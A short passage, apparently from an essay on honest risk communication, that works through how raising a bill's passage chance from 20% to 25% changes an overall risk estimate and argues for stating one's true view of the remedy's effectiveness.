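The rewritten passage is therefore as pessimistic as the writer, but it also shows what a campaign could achieve. Raising the bill's chance of passing from 20% to 25% would cut the overall risk from 60% to about 58.3%.

All this depends on the writer believing that inspectors would have an even chance. If the writer thinks they would have one chance in twenty, the writer should say so, though readers will then have much less reason to call a senator. The writer could look for a stronger measure instead. If there isn't one, the honest version will be discouraging, but readers will know which remedy the writer considered and can argue that it would work better than the writer thinks.
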